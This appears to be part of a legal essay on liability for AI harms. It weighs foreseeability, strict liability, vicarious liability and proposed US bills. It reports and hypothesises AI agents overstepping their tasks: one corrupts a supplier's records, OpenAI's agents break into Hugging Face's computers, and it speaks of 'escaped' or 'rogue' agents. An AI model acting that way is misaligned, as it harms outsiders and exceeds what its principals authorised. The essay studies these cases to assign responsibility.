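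On a negligence claim, a Belgian court would apply Belgian law regardless of what the retailer could foresee. An Oregon court would apply Oregon law unless the retailer's activities made an injury in Belgium foreseeable, which is doubtful for a shop that serves local customers. If the cleaner claimed in a Belgian court that the assistant was a defective product, Article 5 would not determine which law applies, because the retailer never marketed the assistant in Belgium and the cleaner never acquired it. The regulation has no rule for that situation. The court could return to Article 4 and apply Belgian law, or decide that a company with no Belgian market should be judged under its own country's law.

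Under the AI Act, the retailer's assistant is not high-risk, so the main duties that might apply are the transparency duties that the Commission's guidelines cover. The retailer did not supply the assistant in the EU, and the assistant's answer reached Belgium only through copies, which makes its use there highly incidental. On a literal reading of Article 2, however, the answer has been used in Belgium if a cleaner there takes instructions from it.

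The developer sells the same model in Belgium, so it cannot say that it never chose that market. Its position resembles Ford's, although the error reached the cleaner through a copy from Oregon. The exception in Article 5 would not help the developer either, because the developer itself marketed the product in Belgium. If it has money or property in the EU, a Belgian judgment against it would also be easier to collect, because courts in the other member states would normally enforce the judgment. Article 2(1)(c) hardly matters to the developer. As Bartylla notes, that provision covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, and the developer is subject to the Act anyway because it placed its model on the EU market.

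The cleaning firm has no argument about place, and foreseeability has little effect on what the cleaner receives. In Belgium, the employer's compulsory insurance compensates most injuries at work without proof of carelessness, and in return the law bars most lawsuits against the employer. If the cleaner wants further damages, the obvious defendant is the maker of the agent, provided it sold the agent in Belgium.

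### When an agent chooses the market

Suppose a caterer in Ohio, with no thought of dealing with anyone in Portugal, tells an AI agent to find 400 linen napkins for a wedding. The agent rents a server in Ireland, writes to dozens of suppliers, and tests a Portuguese weaving workshop's order form so persistently that it corrupts the workshop's records.

Rules based on the place of damage can handle this fairly well. If the workshop's records count as damaged in Portugal, a Portuguese court would apply Portuguese law under Article 4, regardless of who chose the country. The rented server should not matter much. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a trademark case about an online advertisement, the Court of Justice located the advertiser's conduct at its place of business because the server's location was too uncertain to make jurisdiction foreseeable. But if the workshop kept its records with a cloud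 company in a third country, a court would have to decide whether the damage happened on that company's servers or at the workshop.

The question is harder under American law, because *Briskin* requires the contact to be the defendant's "own choice". If a human buyer working for the caterer had written to the workshop, a court would probably have treated the contact as the caterer's. A court could treat the software's ordinary messages the same way, since the caterer gave the software an open-ended task and wanted the napkins. The damaging tests are harder to attribute to the caterer, who did not want them. Judge Collins, who agreed with the result in *Briskin*, would attribute an electronic system's conduct in a state to people who deliberately intended it to reach that state and act as it did. His approach covers an agent that sends an order as instructed, but does not clearly cover one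 that damages an order form.

The caterer's knowledge raises a similar problem. Shopify knew from its software where Briskin's phone was. The agent may have recorded in its log that it read "Porto" on the workshop's website, but the caterer may never have opened the log. A court could ask instead whether the caterer could have limited the agent to certain countries, much as a website can block visitors by location. Leaving the agent free to contact suppliers anywhere is a choice. It would still be harsh to make a small caterer defend itself in every country its agent contacts. Breyer had the same concern in *McIntyre* about an Appalachian potter who sells cups to a distributor and is then sued in Hawaii over one mug. The agent's developer has less reason to complain if it advertises a product that will deal with suppliers anywhere in the world.

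Companies also use agents to sell. Suppose the company behind a meal-planning app serves only Canada and asks an agent to find new customers. The agent translates the app's sales page into Dutch and signs up 3,000 people in Belgium, one of whom follows a dangerous recipe. Under Article 5, the company could ask for Canadian law if it could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of its app in Belgium. The exception makes sense for a manufacturer whose goods a stranger resells abroad. But this company told the agent to find customers and set no geographic limit, so a court should be slow to accept that it could not have foreseen marketing in a new country.

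## Whether stricter liability would work better than foreseeability

The Canadian company whose agent signed up customers in Belgium could say that it never checked where they lived. That kind of ignorance can help a defendant when liability depends on foreseeability. This is one reason some scholars and politicians want companies to pay for harm from AI even if they could not have foreseen it. Critics of foreseeability also complain that nobody can tell before a trial what a court will consider foreseeable, and that people harmed in new ways get nothing.

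### Uncertainty before trial

The complaint about uncertainty is fair. No lawyer could have told Hughes or Doughty with much confidence who would win, because the results depended on how broadly the judges described a burn. AI agents make outcomes harder to predict. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may have no clear-cut answer when a company's agents break into someone else's computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a statute (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

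Strict liability would shift much of this uncertainty to the question of which activities it covers, which courts would have to decide. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that can only find weaknesses in sophisticated code and one that can only find them in simple code. It is hard to say which of these abilities are dangerous enough for strict liability. A statute could specify which ones qualify, but it could also make negligence more predictable, for example by listing the tests that developers must run before release.

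### Companies that do not look

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane makes the more serious complaint that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that the developers who could learn to predict it have the least incentive to try. We can usually guess what other people will do because their bodies, upbringing and habits are similar to ours. An AI system can sound human without behaving like a human, so those instincts mislead its users. What anyone can foresee therefore depends mostly on how thoroughly the developer tested the system and how much it published.

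Rane objects to developers shifting the blame onto users, and cites *Benavides v Tesla*, where Tesla argued that a driver using its Autopilot system should have been watching the road. In 2025 the jury made Tesla pay, but it put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury therefore rejected Tesla's argument less completely than Rane suggests.

Rane would keep foreseeability but change the starting point. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant possibility of harming someone. A company could rebut these presumptions in four ways:

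- publishing an analysis of the full range of its model's behaviour
- having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses
- releasing data and code that let others check the results
- reviewing any new use of a model that has already passed its tests

This would give companies a reason to test, since without test results they would have no evidence to rebut the presumptions. But the presumption against risky uses is too broad, because human drivers and doctors also make fatal mistakes. A court should compare an AI system with whatever it replaces.

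Ramakrishnan defends negligence but accepts much of the complaint against it. A developer can use a record of thorough testing to prove it took care. The same record may show that its model can cause the injury and that the developer knew this, which could lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had similar reasons not to investigate. In many dangerous industries a regulator can require the tests anyway, but American AI developers face much weaker oversight.

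### Whether a duty to test is enough

In principle, a developer can be negligent for failing to discover a risk, because reasonable care can include investigating. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $2 million, and repairing it costs another $1 million.

- Expected harm without the test: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
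- Expected cost of testing and repair: $2 million + 10% × $1 million = $2.1 million

Skipping the test is careless by Learned Hand's formula. But the developer will pay only if the victims can trace their injuries to its model and prove that a reasonable developer would have run this test. If the developer expects to pay for less than 21% of the harm, it saves money by not testing. Under strict liability, the victims wouldn't have to prove anything about the test, but they would still have to trace their injuries to the model.

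Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could make harm harder to trace. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has logs of how people used it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Suppose the developer expects $30 million of harm if it hosts the model, of which victims could prove 90%, and $100 million if it publishes the weights, of which they could prove 10%. Under strict liability, it would pay $27 million for hosting and $10 million for publishing, the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, it might pay nothing for hosting if it took care, and $10 million for publishing if a court considered that careless.

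That is a good argument, but it depends on courts being willing to find that publishing a model was careless. Many developers publish weights for good reasons, such as letting independent researchers study them.

A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an internet forum, takes the opposite view from Ramakrishnan. The commenter argues that if a company must pay for harm regardless of what it knew, evidence of a risk cannot be used to prove negligence, so the company might as well look for risks. This argument works for flaws that the company can repair cheaply, but less well for flaws it cannot repair, because its findings would then mainly help victims prove their claims. Juries would probably also award more against a company that had known of the danger.

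A duty to test would work better if a missing test counted against the developer. Courts could presume that the test would have found the flaw, much as the UKJT suggests they might view a developer critically if it kept no logs. The presumption would still cover only the tests a court thinks a reasonable developer should run. A developer whose researcher invents a better test would be creating evidence that no competitor has to create, and neither negligence nor strict liability gives it much reason to publish the results.

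### New kinds of harm

Foreseeability is blamed too much for leaving victims uncompensated. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress by talking to them sexually. Both harms are foreseeable, but the victims may still lose because negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem".

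Ramakrishnan would fill the gap by extending the duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person took them. The defrauded customer could then claim for the lost money.

The foreseeability requirement defeats a claim like Doughty's, where nobody could have known about the type of danger. The main argument for strict liability in such cases is fairness, because the company profits from the activity and the victim usually does not. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a farmer's haystack. The judge thought that if the engine did not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, the public would be better off without it.

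### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law applies strict liability to some activities that are very dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes treating advanced AI the same way. Porcaro argues that safeguards will always be imperfect and that juries should not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means. Under this proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full loss. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, whereas the Hugging Face attack mostly exposed data.

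According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil gives a more theoretical reason, which is that courts in negligence cases ask whether a company should have added a precaution, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. If current science offers no way to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, the company missed no precaution and the victim loses. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

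Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be careless. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that argued in its defense that it had released a dangerous model without knowing how to control it would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan is right about the legal rule, but Weil's worry remains in practice, because few claimants could show that a popular model's dangers outweigh its benefits.

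Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability also rests on those benefits. If a model teaches a beginner to program and the beginner uses the lessons to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet, hardly any court would make the developer pay just because its model had taught the thief. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would make its model refuse to discuss doses, even with the many people who need to know, because the developer would bear all the costs of answering while most of the benefits went to other people.

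Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial AI directly. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision whether to answer questions about doses. The developer would keep the subsidy and still gain by refusing. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would help, and no government is likely to run one well.

A narrower rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would avoid most of these examples, but a disaster could cost far more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three levels of safety. The last two columns add the cost of the safety measures to the expected losses:

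| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures because it can lose no more than $5 billion, however large the disaster. On these figures, negligence would push it towards the advanced measures but not the comprehensive ones, although Ramakrishnan argues that it would encourage both because careful companies escape liability. If courts accepted the advanced measures as reasonable, the developer would spend $50 million on them rather than face an expected total of $60 million with the basic ones. If courts demanded the comprehensive measures, it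 would save an expected $140 million by choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance might help, but if insurers could not cover anywhere near $200 billion, a regulator would have to require the measures directly.

### Foreseeability inside strict liability

Even strict liability usually requires some foreseeability. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A developer could therefore still argue that nobody knew its model was dangerous.

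The other requirements are at least as hard for claimants to meet. A user's attack is not a danger that remains when everyone takes care, because the user is committing a crime. As Ramakrishnan notes, the *Restatement* treats gun sales the same way, because the danger comes from improper use. The *Restatement* also treats gas mains as common, even though one company may run them all, because they reach most buildings in a community. By that reasoning, chatbots are probably common too. A laboratory test of hacking agents with their safeguards switched off is a better candidate for strict liability, although its usual victims would lose data.

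Foreseeability also limits which harms strict liability covers. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability because the danger that makes blasting abnormal comes from flying debris and shock waves, and the mink's fright was not part of that danger. The risk standard in negligence follows the same reasoning.

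In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner was liable although he hadn't known that the shafts connected with the mine. UK Human Rights Blog suggests that an escaped AI agent fits the judges' description of something "likely to do mischief if it escapes", but doubts that courts will create a new form of strict liability for one. Modern courts have confined the *Rylands* rule to escapes from land.

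Courts have also made strict liability depend on foreseeability. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery spilled solvent over many years, and it seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. OpenAI would gain little from this limit after July 2026, because agents breaking into other people's computers are now a well-known danger.

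### Treating an agent's acts as the company's own

The forum proposal would make whoever deploys an AI system liable as if they had done what the system did. If a crime or tort requires intent, the court would look for the intent in the AI. OpenAI would therefore be treated as having hacked Hugging Face itself. Lior's proposal would make the person with the most control over an agent its principal, but the forum proposal goes further by including criminal liability. It also goes further than California's AB 316, which only stops defendants from blaming the agent.

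The commenters' best objection is that an AI system is like a dog. If a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be absurd to convict the owner of biting the victim. The proposal's author thinks an AI system is more like an employee. But another commenter points out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one junior employee's misconduct. Stricter liability works better as a rule for compensation than as a basis for criminal conviction.

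This rule would help the customer whom the sales agent defrauded, because the company would be liable for the fraud. But it is not really a no-fault rule, since many torts depend on carelessness. In those cases, a court would have to ask whether the agent was careless and what a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen. An agent that knows a lot of chemistry should foresee the risk of chlorine gas more readily than the shop that deployed the agent.

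Ramakrishnan doubts that vicarious liability can work for foundation models, partly because of the "baseline problem". To decide whether an agent was careless, a court must compare it with something. If the court compares it with an ordinary person, an AI system that diagnoses cancer better than any doctor might never count as careless, even when it makes a mistake that every rival system would have avoided. If the court uses the best rival system instead, the standard rises with every new release, and a hospital using last year's system could be liable for results that would have been excellent a year earlier.

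A court could avoid this problem where the agent does something that would obviously be wrong for anyone, such as theft. Another difficulty is that the forum proposal makes the deployer liable. A developer that publishes its weights for others to run would pay nothing under it, so the riskiest models might end up with small companies that cannot pay damages. The developer would still be liable for its own carelessness under ordinary negligence.

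### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence and make carelessness easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, the claimant could go to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction: the model does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, it violates clear public expectations of safety, or it does something its developer specifically meant it not to do. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

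For example, a chatbot malfunctions if it assures a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Abungu's reform would help claimants establish a duty of care, while Ramakrishnan's would help them prove a breach. Similarly, the new EU directive presumes that a product is defective after an "obvious malfunction".

One objection to stricter liability is that claimants who do not have to prove carelessness have less reason to search a company's records, and such investigations have sometimes exposed dangerous products. Ramakrishnan replies that injured people should not have to bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Claimants would also still have a reason to investigate, because proof of serious wrongdoing can lead to higher damages. The suits against OpenAI already include detailed allegations about rushed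 safety testing.

A harder problem is that one malfunction may not be good evidence of carelessness. Suppose a careful developer's model malfunctions once in every 100 million answers and a careless developer's model does so ten times as often. If each model gives a billion answers, the first will malfunction about 10 times and the second about 100 times. A jury that hears about one malfunction cannot tell whether the developer was careful. It needs the overall rate, which the developer is far more likely to know. This favours the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule, which makes the developer produce the figures. The weaker version should still work well where a model encouraged a user for months, since a careful developer would have had many chances to notice.

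### Regulation and the bills in Congress

Liability makes companies pay only after someone is hurt, and neither strict liability nor negligence gives them enough reason to share what they find. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks before an accident. Rane also wants regulators to require tests and disclose the results. Courts could then use that information to decide what each company should have foreseen. Ramakrishnan would keep tort law as a backstop because regulators may lack expertise or become too close to the industry.

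The White House, by contrast, wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Ramakrishnan is right, that policy relies on companies to discover dangers while giving them a reason not to look for them.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for new AI regulation and more liability at a hearing on 30 September 2026. He summed up the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Ohm, a witness, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

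The bill that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced is less strict than the slogan suggests. 葉 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for an agent's hacking if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. "Should have known" is a foreseeability test, and "reasonable safeguards" is close to the ordinary standard of care. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

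The bill would still make a large difference in a case like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. A claimant would not have to prove that OpenAI intended the agents to enter anyone's computers.

Hawley had already introduced a broader bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary says the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill combines a duty to warn of foreseeable risks with strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products. In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers,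 according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

Two other House bills rely on regulation. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish standards for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A "kill switch" bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*. Those records would help victims under any liability rule, since victims always have to prove what caused the harm. None of these bills appears to have become law by 6 December 2026.

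### Three cases under each rule

The choice of rule matters much more in some cases than in others. The table compares how four rules would probably treat the cleaner's claim against the Oregon retailer, a shooting victim's claim over advice that a chatbot gave the gunman, and a claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI.

| Rule | Copied false answer | User's attack | Agent's intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
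| Ordinary negligence | Arguable, if the retailer should have expected the tip to spread | Depends on duty and on a missed safeguard | Strong on foreseeability, but the loss is mostly financial |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Fails, because the activity is ordinary | Probably fails, because the danger came from a criminal | Possible, if courts extend the rule beyond physical harm |
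| Agent's acts count as the company's own | Easier to prove carelessness, but the spread must still be foreseeable | Succeeds if a person who gave the same help would be liable | Succeeds, because a person who did this would be a hacker |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | Easier to prove carelessness, but the spread must still be foreseeable | Easier if the chatbot encouraged violence, no easier if it answered innocent-looking questions | Easier to prove carelessness, and the wider duty could cover financial loss |

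Hugging Face would gain the most from a change. It was the victim of conduct that would plainly be wrong if a person did it. Its main obstacles to recovering damages are the rule on financial loss and the need to prove carelessness. Either treating the agents' acts as OpenAI's own or adopting Ramakrishnan's version of negligence would deal with both.

The shooting victim would gain less from stricter liability, because a person who answers an innocent-looking question from a murderer is not usually liable either. The outcome would depend more on what the chatbot said than on which rule the court applied.

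The cleaner would find it easier to prove that the answer was careless, but the main difficulty is that the answer was given to a customer in Oregon and used in a workplace in Belgium. No rule in the table would make the retailer pay regardless of whether it should have expected its answer to be used so far from the original customer.
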